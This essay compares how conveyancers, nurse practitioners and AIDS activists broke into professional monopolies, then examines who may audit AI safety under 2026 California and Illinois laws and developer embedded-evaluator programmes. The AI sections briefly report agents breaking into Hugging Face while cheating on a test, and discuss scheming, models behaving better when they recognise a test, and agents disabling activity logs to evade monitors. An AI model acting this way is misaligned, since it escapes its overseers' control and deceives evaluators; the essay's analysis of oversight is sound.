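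A royal commission recommended keeping the monopoly in 1979. Consumer groups disagreed, and in 1983 Austin Mitchell, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to end the monopoly. The bill won an early vote in the House of Commons, and Mitchell withdrew it after the government promised its own law. The *Administration of Justice Act 1985* created a new occupation, the licensed conveyancer, and a council to license and regulate its members. The first began to practise in 1987.

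Solicitors changed their prices before they had any licensed competitors. Domberger and Sherr (1987), in *Competition in Conveyancing*, studied charges between 1983 and 1985, using figures from clients rather than solicitors. They found that the threat of competition had significantly altered how solicitors priced the work. Solicitors had usually charged more to transfer an expensive house than a cheap one, although the work is much the same. Domberger and Sherr (1989), in *The impact of competition on pricing and quality of legal services*, reported less of this price discrimination, lower charges and more satisfied clients.

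The price evidence suggests that the monopoly had kept fees up, since solicitors who could cut their fees in 1985 could presumably have cut them earlier. But the Law Society also began to let solicitors advertise in 1984, which probably pushed prices down too. The evidence on quality is weaker, because a client can tell whether her solicitor returns her calls but may not discover for years that he overlooked a neighbour's right to cross her garden.

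The Legal Services Act 2007 kept conveyancing on a list of reserved activities, along with work such as conducting lawsuits, and let several professional bodies authorise people to do this work. It put these bodies under the supervision of a new Legal Services Board and made them separate their regulatory work from promoting their members' interests. It also allowed "alternative business structures", which are firms that non-lawyers may own or manage.

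According to Legal Futures' *Leading conveyancing firms gain ABS status*, the conveyancers' council had already accepted outside investors for more than a decade when two of the best-known practices became alternative business structures. First Title, part of an American financial company, owned one of them, and estate agents owned most of the other. An estate agent usually earns nothing unless the sale goes through, but a good conveyancer sometimes has to advise a buyer to pull out. Opening ownership can therefore bring in competitors but also give conveyancers a new reason to overlook problems.

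The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, has twice reviewed how well the legal market works. In 2016 only 16 per cent of solicitors and 22 per cent of licensed conveyancers showed prices on their websites, so after three decades the conveyancers were hardly more open about price than the solicitors they competed with. Their regulators began requiring published prices in December 2018, and a later Legal Services Board study found that 73 per cent of conveyancers published them. Today's Conveyancer's *CMA review of legal services* quotes the CMA's 2020 conclusion that the changes had only "a limited impact on the intensity of competition". This conclusion applies to the price rules, not to the 2007 Act as a whole. The CMA had also concluded in 2016 that the regulatory framework was poorly matched to risk and treated providers inconsistently.

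Licensed conveyancers remain a small group. Legal Futures' *Conveyancing clients “starting to shop around more”* counted 212 firms regulated by the council, 30 per cent of them alternative business structures, in a market with thousands of solicitors' firms. Licensed conveyancers probably affected prices in the 1980s more because solicitors feared them than because of how many houses they transferred.

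The new occupation quickly acquired the usual features of a profession. The 1985 Act required the Council for Licensed Conveyancers to set examinations and practical training, and let it demand a minimum general education. A clerk who had handled house sales in a solicitor's office for twenty years still needed a licence before she could set up on her own. By 2020 the council also regulated specialists in probate, the legal work of settling a dead person's estate, so the occupation had expanded into a neighbouring field, much as Abbott would expect.

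Licensed conveyancers still have an easier entry route than solicitors. LawCabs' careers guide *Licensed Conveyancers* lists two diplomas as the academic requirement, and students need no earlier qualifications to start the first.

Self-interest alone does not explain these requirements. A conveyancer may hold the whole price of a client's house for a day or two, and could lose or steal it. Ireland's competition regulator, which has little reason to favour lawyers, proposed similar safeguards for an Irish conveyancing profession in its *Submission to LSRA Conveyancing* (2022): a council, compulsory insurance, a compensation fund that conveyancers would pay for, and a binding code of ethics.

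### Nurse practitioners and the doctor's signature

In the early 1960s American states defined medicine so broadly that a nurse who diagnosed an ear infection and prescribed a drug for it was generally breaking the law. Nurses worked under doctors' orders, a settlement that Abbott called subordination. In 1965 Loretta Ford, a nurse, and Henry Silver, a paediatrician, started a course at the University of Colorado that trained nurses to provide routine care for children and treat common illnesses. They called the graduates nurse practitioners. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, attribute the growth of the occupation to doctors' increasing specialisation, worsening access to care and new federal money for training. Some doctors wanted the help, so this contest differed from the one between solicitors and conveyancers.

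In 1971 Idaho became the first state to recognise diagnosis and treatment as part of nurse practitioners' work, and other states followed at very different speeds. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) now groups states by how much they let nurse practitioners do. AANP's *State Practice Environment* (2026) defines full practice as letting them examine patients, order tests, diagnose and prescribe under the authority of the nursing board alone. Other states require a career-long agreement with another health provider, usually a doctor, require career-long supervision, or limit the settings in which nurse practitioners may do part of their work.

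Daily Nurse, a nursing news site, counted 26 full-practice states for nurse practitioners in April 2022, after New York and Kansas changed their laws. AANP's *New Survey Shows Michiganders Face Growing Wait Times* (2026) put the number at 27 in June 2026, along with Washington, DC, and two territories. *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026) gave the same figure in July. Wisconsin's law took effect on 1 September, but the Wisconsin Nurses Association had already called it the 29th full-practice state when the governor signed the law. The counts probably differ because many states attach conditions to independence, and people can disagree about which conditions are too restrictive for a state to count as full-practice.

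Wisconsin is an example of how such conditions arise. The governor vetoed similar bills in two earlier sessions, and the state medical society opposed them. According to WisBusiness' *FRI Health Care Report*, supporters then added a minimum number of clinical hours, the society became neutral, and the governor signed. According to National Law Review's *Wisconsin's APRN Modernization Act* (2026), a nurse needs 3,840 hours of professional nursing and another 3,840 of advanced practice, each equal to about two years of full-time work. During the advanced hours, a doctor or dentist must be available for consultation and accept responsibility for the nurse's work.

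The supervision requirement is relevant to the work, since a new nurse practitioner has much less training than a new doctor, but it also lets doctors influence how many of their future competitors qualify. Phillips (2026) reports in *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* that nurses in some states struggle to find a supervisor, especially in rural areas, and that some doctors charge them high fees.

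Nurses who can practise independently under state law may still depend on a doctor to get paid. Reynolds (2026), in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*, warns that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, may still require a doctor's involvement before it pays. Phillips found that in most states some insurers or public programmes pay nurse practitioners only 75 to 85 per cent of the doctor's rate for equivalent services. A nurse who can legally open her own clinic may therefore be unable to afford to run it.

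Doctors' associations still win many of these contests. The AMA's *April 24, 2026: State Advocacy Update* lists six states where bills to remove doctors' involvement failed this year, including Tennessee. NCSBN (2026), the national body of nursing boards, reports that Tennessee and New Jersey had both committed to full practice authority under a federal rural health funding programme. New Jersey did pass a law that lets nurse practitioners in primary or behavioural health care prescribe independently after 5,000 hours, but NJBIZ's *Sherrill signs advanced practice nurses reform bill* (2026) quotes a complaint that it excludes nurses in general obstetrics and aesthetic medicine.

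Nursing has new entry barriers of its own. NCSBN reports that in November 2025 Alabama's nursing board began requiring 3,000 hours of clinical practice as a registered nurse before anyone could become a nurse practitioner or nurse-midwife. A state review in Utah has recommended a similar requirement. Applicants who go straight from a nursing degree to advanced training may or may not be safe, but the people deciding in Alabama include members of the occupation they want to join.

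### Do the nurses do as well as doctors?

Two studies dominate this argument. In 2000, Mundinger, Kane and Lenz published a trial that randomly assigned 1,316 patients who had come to an emergency department or urgent care centre in New York to a nurse practitioner or a doctor for continuing primary care. The nurses worked in an independent practice, could prescribe and admit patients to hospital, and had the same productivity targets as the doctors. Keegan, in *Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners*, dates the trial from August 1995 to October 1997 and reports that researchers interviewed patients after six months and used records of their health service use after six months and a year.

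The two groups did about equally well. Patients with asthma or diabetes had similar results, and those with high blood pressure had slightly lower diastolic pressure when nurses treated them. Both groups used about the same amount of other care. Overall satisfaction was the same at first, but at six months patients rated doctors slightly higher than nurses on one of four measures, 4.2 against 4.1 out of 5.

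Random assignment is the trial's great strength, because it prevents healthier patients from going disproportionately to the nurses. Its weaknesses are its patient population, its length and the number of nurses. The AMA complained that the population was narrow, mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women on public insurance, according to California Healthline's *JAMA*. The internist Harold Sox called the evidence that the two professions were interchangeable "far from convincing", according to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000). Six months is also a short time to detect harm from, say, a missed cancer.

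The trial's most serious problem is its small number of nurses. The *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care can provide equivalent care to doctors* lists only seven nurse practitioners in it, against 17 doctors. With 1,316 patients, the trial could measure accurately how those seven performed, but its results are a poor guide to other nurse practitioners if the seven were unusually good, as the staff of a university's showcase practice may be.

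Chan and Chen examined 1.1 million visits to 44 emergency departments of the U.S. Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans. The visits involved 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 doctors and took place between January 2017 and January 2020, after the agency had let nurse practitioners work without supervision.

Patients who saw a nurse practitioner left sooner, cost less to treat and had fewer preventable hospital stays afterwards, but they were also younger and healthier to begin with, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Chan and Chen therefore relied on the staff rota. Suppose two similar patients arrive at the same hospital on Tuesday mornings in March, one when two nurse practitioners are on duty and the other when there are none. The first is more likely to see a nurse practitioner for reasons unrelated to her health, because the hospital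 drew up the rota before she fell ill. Comparing many such patients shows what difference the type of practitioner makes.

Nurse practitioners kept patients 11 per cent longer than doctors did and raised the cost of the visit by 7 per cent. They also raised preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days by 20 per cent, or about two or three extra stays per 1,000 visits. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths. They estimated that sending a quarter of patients to nurse practitioners would cost the agency an extra $129 million a year, even after allowing for the nurses' pay, which was about half the doctors'.

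The method is valid only if nothing else that affects the results changed on days with more nurse practitioners. Chan and Chen checked the patients, the doctors on duty, the waiting times and the total staffing, and found nothing that would explain the results. The estimates are convincing for these departments. They are weaker evidence about a clinic that mostly treats sore throats and high blood pressure, because Chan and Chen found smaller differences in cost and length of stay for simpler cases. The extra cost of using nurse practitioners for the least complex quarter of patients was about a fifth of the extra cost for an average quarter.

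The two studies are easier to reconcile than the lobbying suggests, because Mundinger's patients needed routine care while Chan and Chen's included people with heart attacks. The AMA publicises the second study in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, and the average result supports doctors' claim that their longer training matters. But the study also found far more variation within each profession than between them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen doctor 38 per cent of the time. The difference in annual spending between a strong and a weak practitioner in the same profession was about three times the average difference between the professions.

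This result matters for any licence that relies on training. Doctors do better on average than nurses in emergency departments, but a hospital could gain more by finding its weak doctors than by replacing its nurses. Chan and Chen found that pay and the difficulty of assigned cases were strongly related to profession but only weakly related to individual performance.

Neither study compared care from nurse practitioners with no care, which is the alternative for some patients. A third of the Michigan voters in the AANP's survey said they had waited unreasonably long for an appointment in the past year. The AANP has an interest in that answer, but there is a shortage of primary care doctors.

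### AIDS activists learn the science

Scientists' control over the design of drug trials rested on their credentials and on two federal agencies, not on a statutory monopoly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which drugs companies could sell, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a network of publicly funded AIDS trials. In the mid-1980s people with AIDS were dying without an effective treatment, and they wanted experimental drugs that these agencies controlled.

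Activists first demanded faster approval and set up buyers' clubs that imported unproven drugs. Then they realised that faster approval was little use if there were few drugs to approve, and turned to the trials. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they came to be heard. Demonstrations of more than 1,000 people at the FDA in 1988 and the NIH in 1990 got officials' attention, but activists had to know the subject to argue about the details of a trial.

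Mark Harrington, who became a leader of the New York group ACT UP, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Activists often started with the plan for a single trial and then learned the biology behind it. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he thought Harrington later became a sophisticated contributor.

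The activists needed leverage as well as knowledge. A trial needs patients who will enrol, take the assigned pills and not secretly take others. The activists persuaded researchers that they spoke for these patients, which gave researchers a practical reason to listen. They also combined arguments about fairness with arguments about method. Early trials enrolled mostly middle-class white men. The activists argued that including women, drug users and other groups would share a possible benefit more fairly and show whether the drug worked in the people who would take it.

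The activists also took sides in an existing argument among doctors. Some researchers wanted trials with very similar patients who took only the drug under test, because the results would be easier to interpret. Others, following a 1983 article by Alvan Feinstein of Yale, wanted trials to resemble ordinary practice. The activist Terry Sutton could not join a trial of a drug that he hoped would save his sight, because he had previously taken another drug for the same condition. Activists argued that such rules drove desperate patients to lie about their medicines, which made the data from supposedly clean trials unreliable.

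Researchers opened trials to patients with a wider range of medical histories and test results, recruited more diverse groups, and allowed patients to take other medicines during a trial. Activists became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and representatives at FDA advisory meetings. Epstein says the activists won what Abbott calls an advisory jurisdiction.

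It is harder to judge how much of this the activists caused. Many of the changes were already normal in cancer trials, as statisticians who had moved from cancer to AIDS knew. The activists probably hastened reforms that part of the profession already wanted, much as the psychologists' lawsuit did among psychoanalysts. Epstein's evidence, mostly interviews and activists' publications, shows convincingly that scientists came to treat some lay people as colleagues, but it does not measure whether researchers found good drugs sooner under the new rules.

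As the activists succeeded and learned more, some of them, particularly on the East Coast, came to prefer the stricter trials they had criticised. In 1988 activists had written that it was unethical to give any seriously ill patient a placebo, or dummy treatment. By 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no treatment was known to work. That year the Treatment Action Group, which Harrington and others had formed after leaving ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush approval of a new drug, saquinavir, before a large trial had tested it. Other activists objected strongly because early access had been the movement's original demand.

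A patient with months to live may reasonably accept a risk that a regulator would refuse on his behalf. Martin Delaney, who led the campaign in San Francisco, had joined a hepatitis trial that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and he thought it a fair deal, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997). But if every patient takes an untested drug, nobody finds out whether it works, and later patients may spend their last months on a useless drug. The activists who had learned the science could see this problem more clearly, which made them better advisers but less typical of the people they represented.

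The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz, whom Epstein quotes, described a divide in ACT UP between "lay expert" activists and "lay lay" activists. The lay experts were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, like many of the scientists, and others resented their easier access to officials. Disputes over strategy and access contributed to splits in several cities. Michelle Roland, an activist who later trained as a doctor, said she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. Epstein found little evidence that officials had bought off the lay experts. Years of meetings with scientists seem to have been enough to change the lay experts' idea of a good trial.

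### What each group needed, and who stayed outside

| Group | What kept it out | What it needed | Who was still outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyancers | A statute reserving paid work | A majority in Parliament and a syllabus | Experienced people without a licence |
| Nurse practitioners | Medical and nursing laws in every state | A majority in each state, and often years of supervised practice | New graduates and nurses without advanced training |
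| AIDS activists | Researchers' credentials and control of funding | Technical knowledge and patients whom researchers needed | Patients without the time or education to learn the science |

Parliament could admit conveyancers with one Act, so solicitors had one chance to stop it. American doctors can fight reform state by state and try again the next year, which is one reason nurse practitioners have needed sixty years to win about half the country. The slower route also lets cautious states watch what happens in bolder ones, and lets researchers compare them. England changed its rules everywhere at once, so Domberger and Sherr had to compare one year with another.

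The activists moved faster than the nurses because they did not need a legislature to act, but they depended on researchers' need for volunteers. Epstein noted that their special contribution was less clear when they turned to laboratory research, where patients are not participants. People who want a say in how companies test advanced AI have a similar problem. A company can run most of its tests without the cooperation of the people a dangerous system might harm, so those people cannot slow the work by refusing to take part.

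All three groups practised what Parkin called usurpation, and each created a barrier that others then had to cross. The barriers that conveyancers and nurses set are easier to see and challenge. A clerk can read the conveyancers' syllabus and take the examination, and a nurse who thinks Alabama's 3,000-hour requirement is excessive can complain to the board or ask the legislature to overrule it. ACT UP's lay experts had no syllabus or board. Joining them took free evenings, confidence with scientific papers and an invitation to the right meetings, and someone who was not invited had no rule she could ask anybody to change.

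## Who may judge whether AI is safe: the present contest and the new audit laws

AI evaluators, like ACT UP's lay experts, gained influence without passing an official examination. Most newcomers enter the field by getting a job at one of a few organisations or a place on a selective training programme such as MATS, which pairs them with established researchers. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws that will regulate part of the work, and several occupations now want to do that work.

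### Who wants the work

There is no agreed count of people working on AI safety. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats the film *The AI Doc*'s figures of more than 20,000 people working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focused on safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the staff of each organisation and arrives at about 600 full-time workers on technical safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The film's figure looks too low if it is meant to include the developers' own safety teams, but the right figure depends on whose work counts as safety.

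Developers' own safety staff see the most, including unreleased models and their colleagues' doubts, but they depend on the company for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make outside evaluation harder even if OpenAI's account is correct.

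Outside evaluators are fewer and mostly non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have named six between them, and METR works with both companies. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Non-profits that refuse developers' money need another source of funding, and philanthropy in this field comes largely from a few donors, the biggest being Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Philanthropic funding makes evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess, but it gives a few donors a lot of influence over which evaluators exist.

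Accountants and other assurance firms have long checked whether companies' controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that credible AI audits need the standards of competence and independence that the assurance profession has spent decades developing. Her firm sells such audits, so she has an interest in this conclusion, but she concedes that neither assurance experience nor technical skill qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

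Insurers have joined the accountants. The accountants' institute, the AICPA, now offers a joint service with AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents. The service combines the accountants' usual examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. An insurer has good reason to want accurate tests, because it pays when an agent fails. But it has little reason to care about damage beyond its policy's limit, and the worst AI accidents would far exceed any such limit.

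Security testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, also claim relevant experience. When Anthropic let a METR team into the company, Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quoted Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having no outsiders there.

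Governments also employ evaluators. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models, usually with the developers' cooperation. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for these models commits developers of the riskiest ones to use outside evaluators. A developer can be excused if it searches early and finds nobody suitably qualified, so a shortage of recognised evaluators would weaken the commitment.

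### What counts as AI safety

Occupations can disagree about what an AI accident is, much as they did about heavy drinking. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A security tester can describe this as an intrusion and look for the weakness that let the agents out. An accountant can describe it as a failure of internal controls. Apollo Research's specialists trace it to training. Their *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the incident arose so early in development that testing the finished model could not have caught it.

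California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a court accepts these allegations, the remedy might focus more on the company's managers than on its models.

These descriptions can all be true, so the evidence will not settle which occupation should lead. The occupations also disagree about which harms matter. Researchers who study discrimination have long objected that people discussing AI safety put hypothetical disasters ahead of present harms, such as software that unfairly rejects job applicants. Others reply that a disaster could kill far more people than any existing system harms. Governments have taken sides by deciding what their staff will study. When the British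 government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The new laws also differ in scope. Illinois's law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. California's laws on auditors cover AI systems of any size, so the same register could list auditors of a small company's recruitment software and auditors of a leading developer's defences against bioweapons.

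### California's register and its designated experts

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that use the term "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

The law AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must provide contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a written procedure that names the standards they follow. The state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, can charge only enough to cover its costs and must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement.

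In Friedman's terms this is registration, because the law sets no examination and gives the agency no list of qualifications to check. The self-taught auditor imagined earlier could fill in the form, pay the fee and start work. But the law attaches more conditions than Friedman's version did. Auditors may not check their own work, must report what they could not examine, and must assign people who together have the necessary skills. The agency can strike off an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to put things right, and the auditor can then no longer do the work.

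The register could become a licence without another vote in the legislature. The law lets the agency adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. If the agency defined competence as three years at a recognised evaluator, it would shut out self-taught auditors, much as Illinois's medical board once extended its power to midwives. The agency would have to show that such a rule was reasonably necessary for the law's purposes and follow the state's public rule-making procedure.

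It is also unclear how much work the law reserves for registered auditors. A test of whether a model can write malicious code is probably not a covered audit, because it examines the model, not a control. But another California law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer commits in its framework to monitoring its agents, an evaluator who checks the monitoring may be checking a control that state law requires. Whether METR has to register for a job could therefore depend on the developer's own framework.

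The ban covers any "person", but the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses systems on behalf of a third party. Read literally, the law would let employees who audit their own company's controls neither register nor continue auditing. The legislature presumably did not intend this, and the agency can clarify it.

The law gives accountants special treatment. They have to register, but the law treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its requirements on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards, including the AICPA's code of conduct. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants and will investigate under its existing procedures. The agency handles non-accountants itself. The AICPA lost control of public company audits in 2002, but California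 now accepts its standards in a new kind of audit.

This saves accountants from following two sets of rules, and their standards cover conflicts of interest. But the profession developed those standards mainly for financial accounts and company controls, and a firm can follow them fully and still not know how a model might deceive it. The profession's rules also require competence, so the result will depend on how strictly the accountancy board applies that requirement to AI.

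The legislature also weakened a rule on changing jobs. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. It also stops an audit firm from assigning someone who worked for the company on the matters under audit within the previous 12 months. The weaker rule lets the few people with the right skills change jobs more easily, but it leaves auditors tempted to favour a possible future employer. A similar temptation led PCAOB staff to leak inspection lists to KPMG.

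Under the other law, SB 813, an AI auditor that the same agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems is called an independent verification organisation (IVO). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, which requires the agency to publish criteria and application requirements for IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example for misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

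This is closest to Friedman's certification, although "accreditation" is more exact because it applies to organisations. Other auditors can do the same work without the title. Under the law's explicit terms, no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme voluntary. It also presents the law as helping to keep AI safe, which depends on developers choosing to use it.

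Developers may still want an IVO's approval because it could help them in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the law makes an audit that followed a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence. For example, if a chatbot helped a customer damage a water supply, the developer could show the jury a clean audit, and the victims could argue that the auditor never tested for such misuse. IVO designation becomes more valuable as juries give these audits more weight.

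IVOs can accept payment from the companies they assess, as financial auditors do, if the amount does not depend on the result. This prevents companies from buying approval outright, but a company can still choose a more lenient auditor the next year.

The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and the groups must include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The engineers and the experts would each gain from standards that suited them. Unlike North Carolina's dentists, however, they only advise, and a state agency makes the decisions.

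### Where the demand comes from

Unlike either California law, Illinois's SB 315 creates customers for auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, the other two states with comparable laws on these developers, do not require audits. The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

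The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

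The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly requires it to write a safety framework, follow it and publish honest reports. The developer chooses the thresholds in its framework. If it sets a high threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities and its model stays below that threshold, the auditor can report full compliance even if she thinks the threshold is reckless. In Abbott's terms, the developer's staff keep control of diagnosis, and the auditor checks that they followed their own method.

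Illinois requires auditors to demonstrate competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of these models, but it keeps no list of approved auditors. An accounting firm could therefore win the contract and hire AI safety specialists to do the technical part. That would resemble the settlement between English solicitors and their managing clerks. The specialists could also set up their own firms and hire accountants, and it is not yet clear which will happen.

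The law also bars a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. This could matter to Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic has named as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies run a joint business group and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Whether these ties count as a financial interest would depend on how regulators or courts read the phrase.

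Demand for auditors also comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the results. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document creates no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and does not name the auditors. Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

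At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Companies that meet the first deadline will choose their auditors before California has published any criteria. Desai's main complaint is that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

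| Measure | What it does | Level of control |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 | Bars unregistered auditors from covered audits from 2029 | Registration, with conduct rules |
| California's SB 813 | Lets expert auditors apply for a state designation | Certification of organisations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Makes large developers buy an audit every year from 2028 | None, though the auditor must be competent and independent |
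| White House accord | Commits six companies to outside audits or evaluations | None |

None of these is licensure in Friedman's sense, but together they could amount to it. If Illinois decided that only an IVO had demonstrated competence, a voluntary title in one state would become a requirement for performing mandatory audits in another. American medical schools went through a similar change when state boards adopted the AMA's private grades. Congress could also override the arrangement in practice, because Illinois can instead accept compliance with a federal law that requires equivalent independent audits.

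### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The developers' own promises may affect daily work sooner than the laws. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Apollo Research argues for embedding auditors inside AI companies because testing a finished model misses too much. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. The first two points are convincing, since nobody can inspect internal procedures by questioning a finished model. Embedding may not solve the third, because a model that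 recognises an outsider's test might recognise an insider's too.

METR's team began work at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should have technical expertise and hold no shares in the company. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly and discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

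In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Congress made a similar judgment about company auditors after Enron. The proposed rule would benefit the letter's signatories by excluding many of the consultancies and accounting firms that compete with them for this work. By the test set out earlier, it still looks more protective than selfish, because an evaluator's commercial ties are relevant to the quality of an evaluation.

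OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish.

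The terms give Apollo's assessors less access than an employee has. They can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

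Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms, though they do give Apollo one valuable right. It can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether a clean result reflects a narrow investigation.

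Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For example, if a company claims that its monitors would catch an agent switching off its own activity log, the evaluator could build an agent that tries to do this. The worst AI failures are too rare to reveal which evaluators are good, and this approach partly addresses that problem because it can expose a false claim in weeks, without waiting for an accident. The company still decides which claims to make, unless evaluators can insist on others.

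### The Brundage proposal

The public should have less confidence in a six-week evaluation than in one with permanent access to a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest requires continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

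Suppose two developers announce that they have passed an audit. One gave its auditor some documents and a few interviews, while the other gave its auditor continuous access to its computers and a way to confirm that nothing was missing. Under the present laws, both could say "audited". Assurance levels would let a customer or a foreign government see the difference without understanding the technical work.

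The proposal also includes tiered accreditation, so that an auditor would need approval suited to the difficulty of the work, and an "auditor of auditors", roughly like the PCAOB for accounting firms. California's laws contain a small part of this. The agency can designate and remove IVOs, but there is only one grade of IVO, and the agency is not required to inspect their audits regularly.

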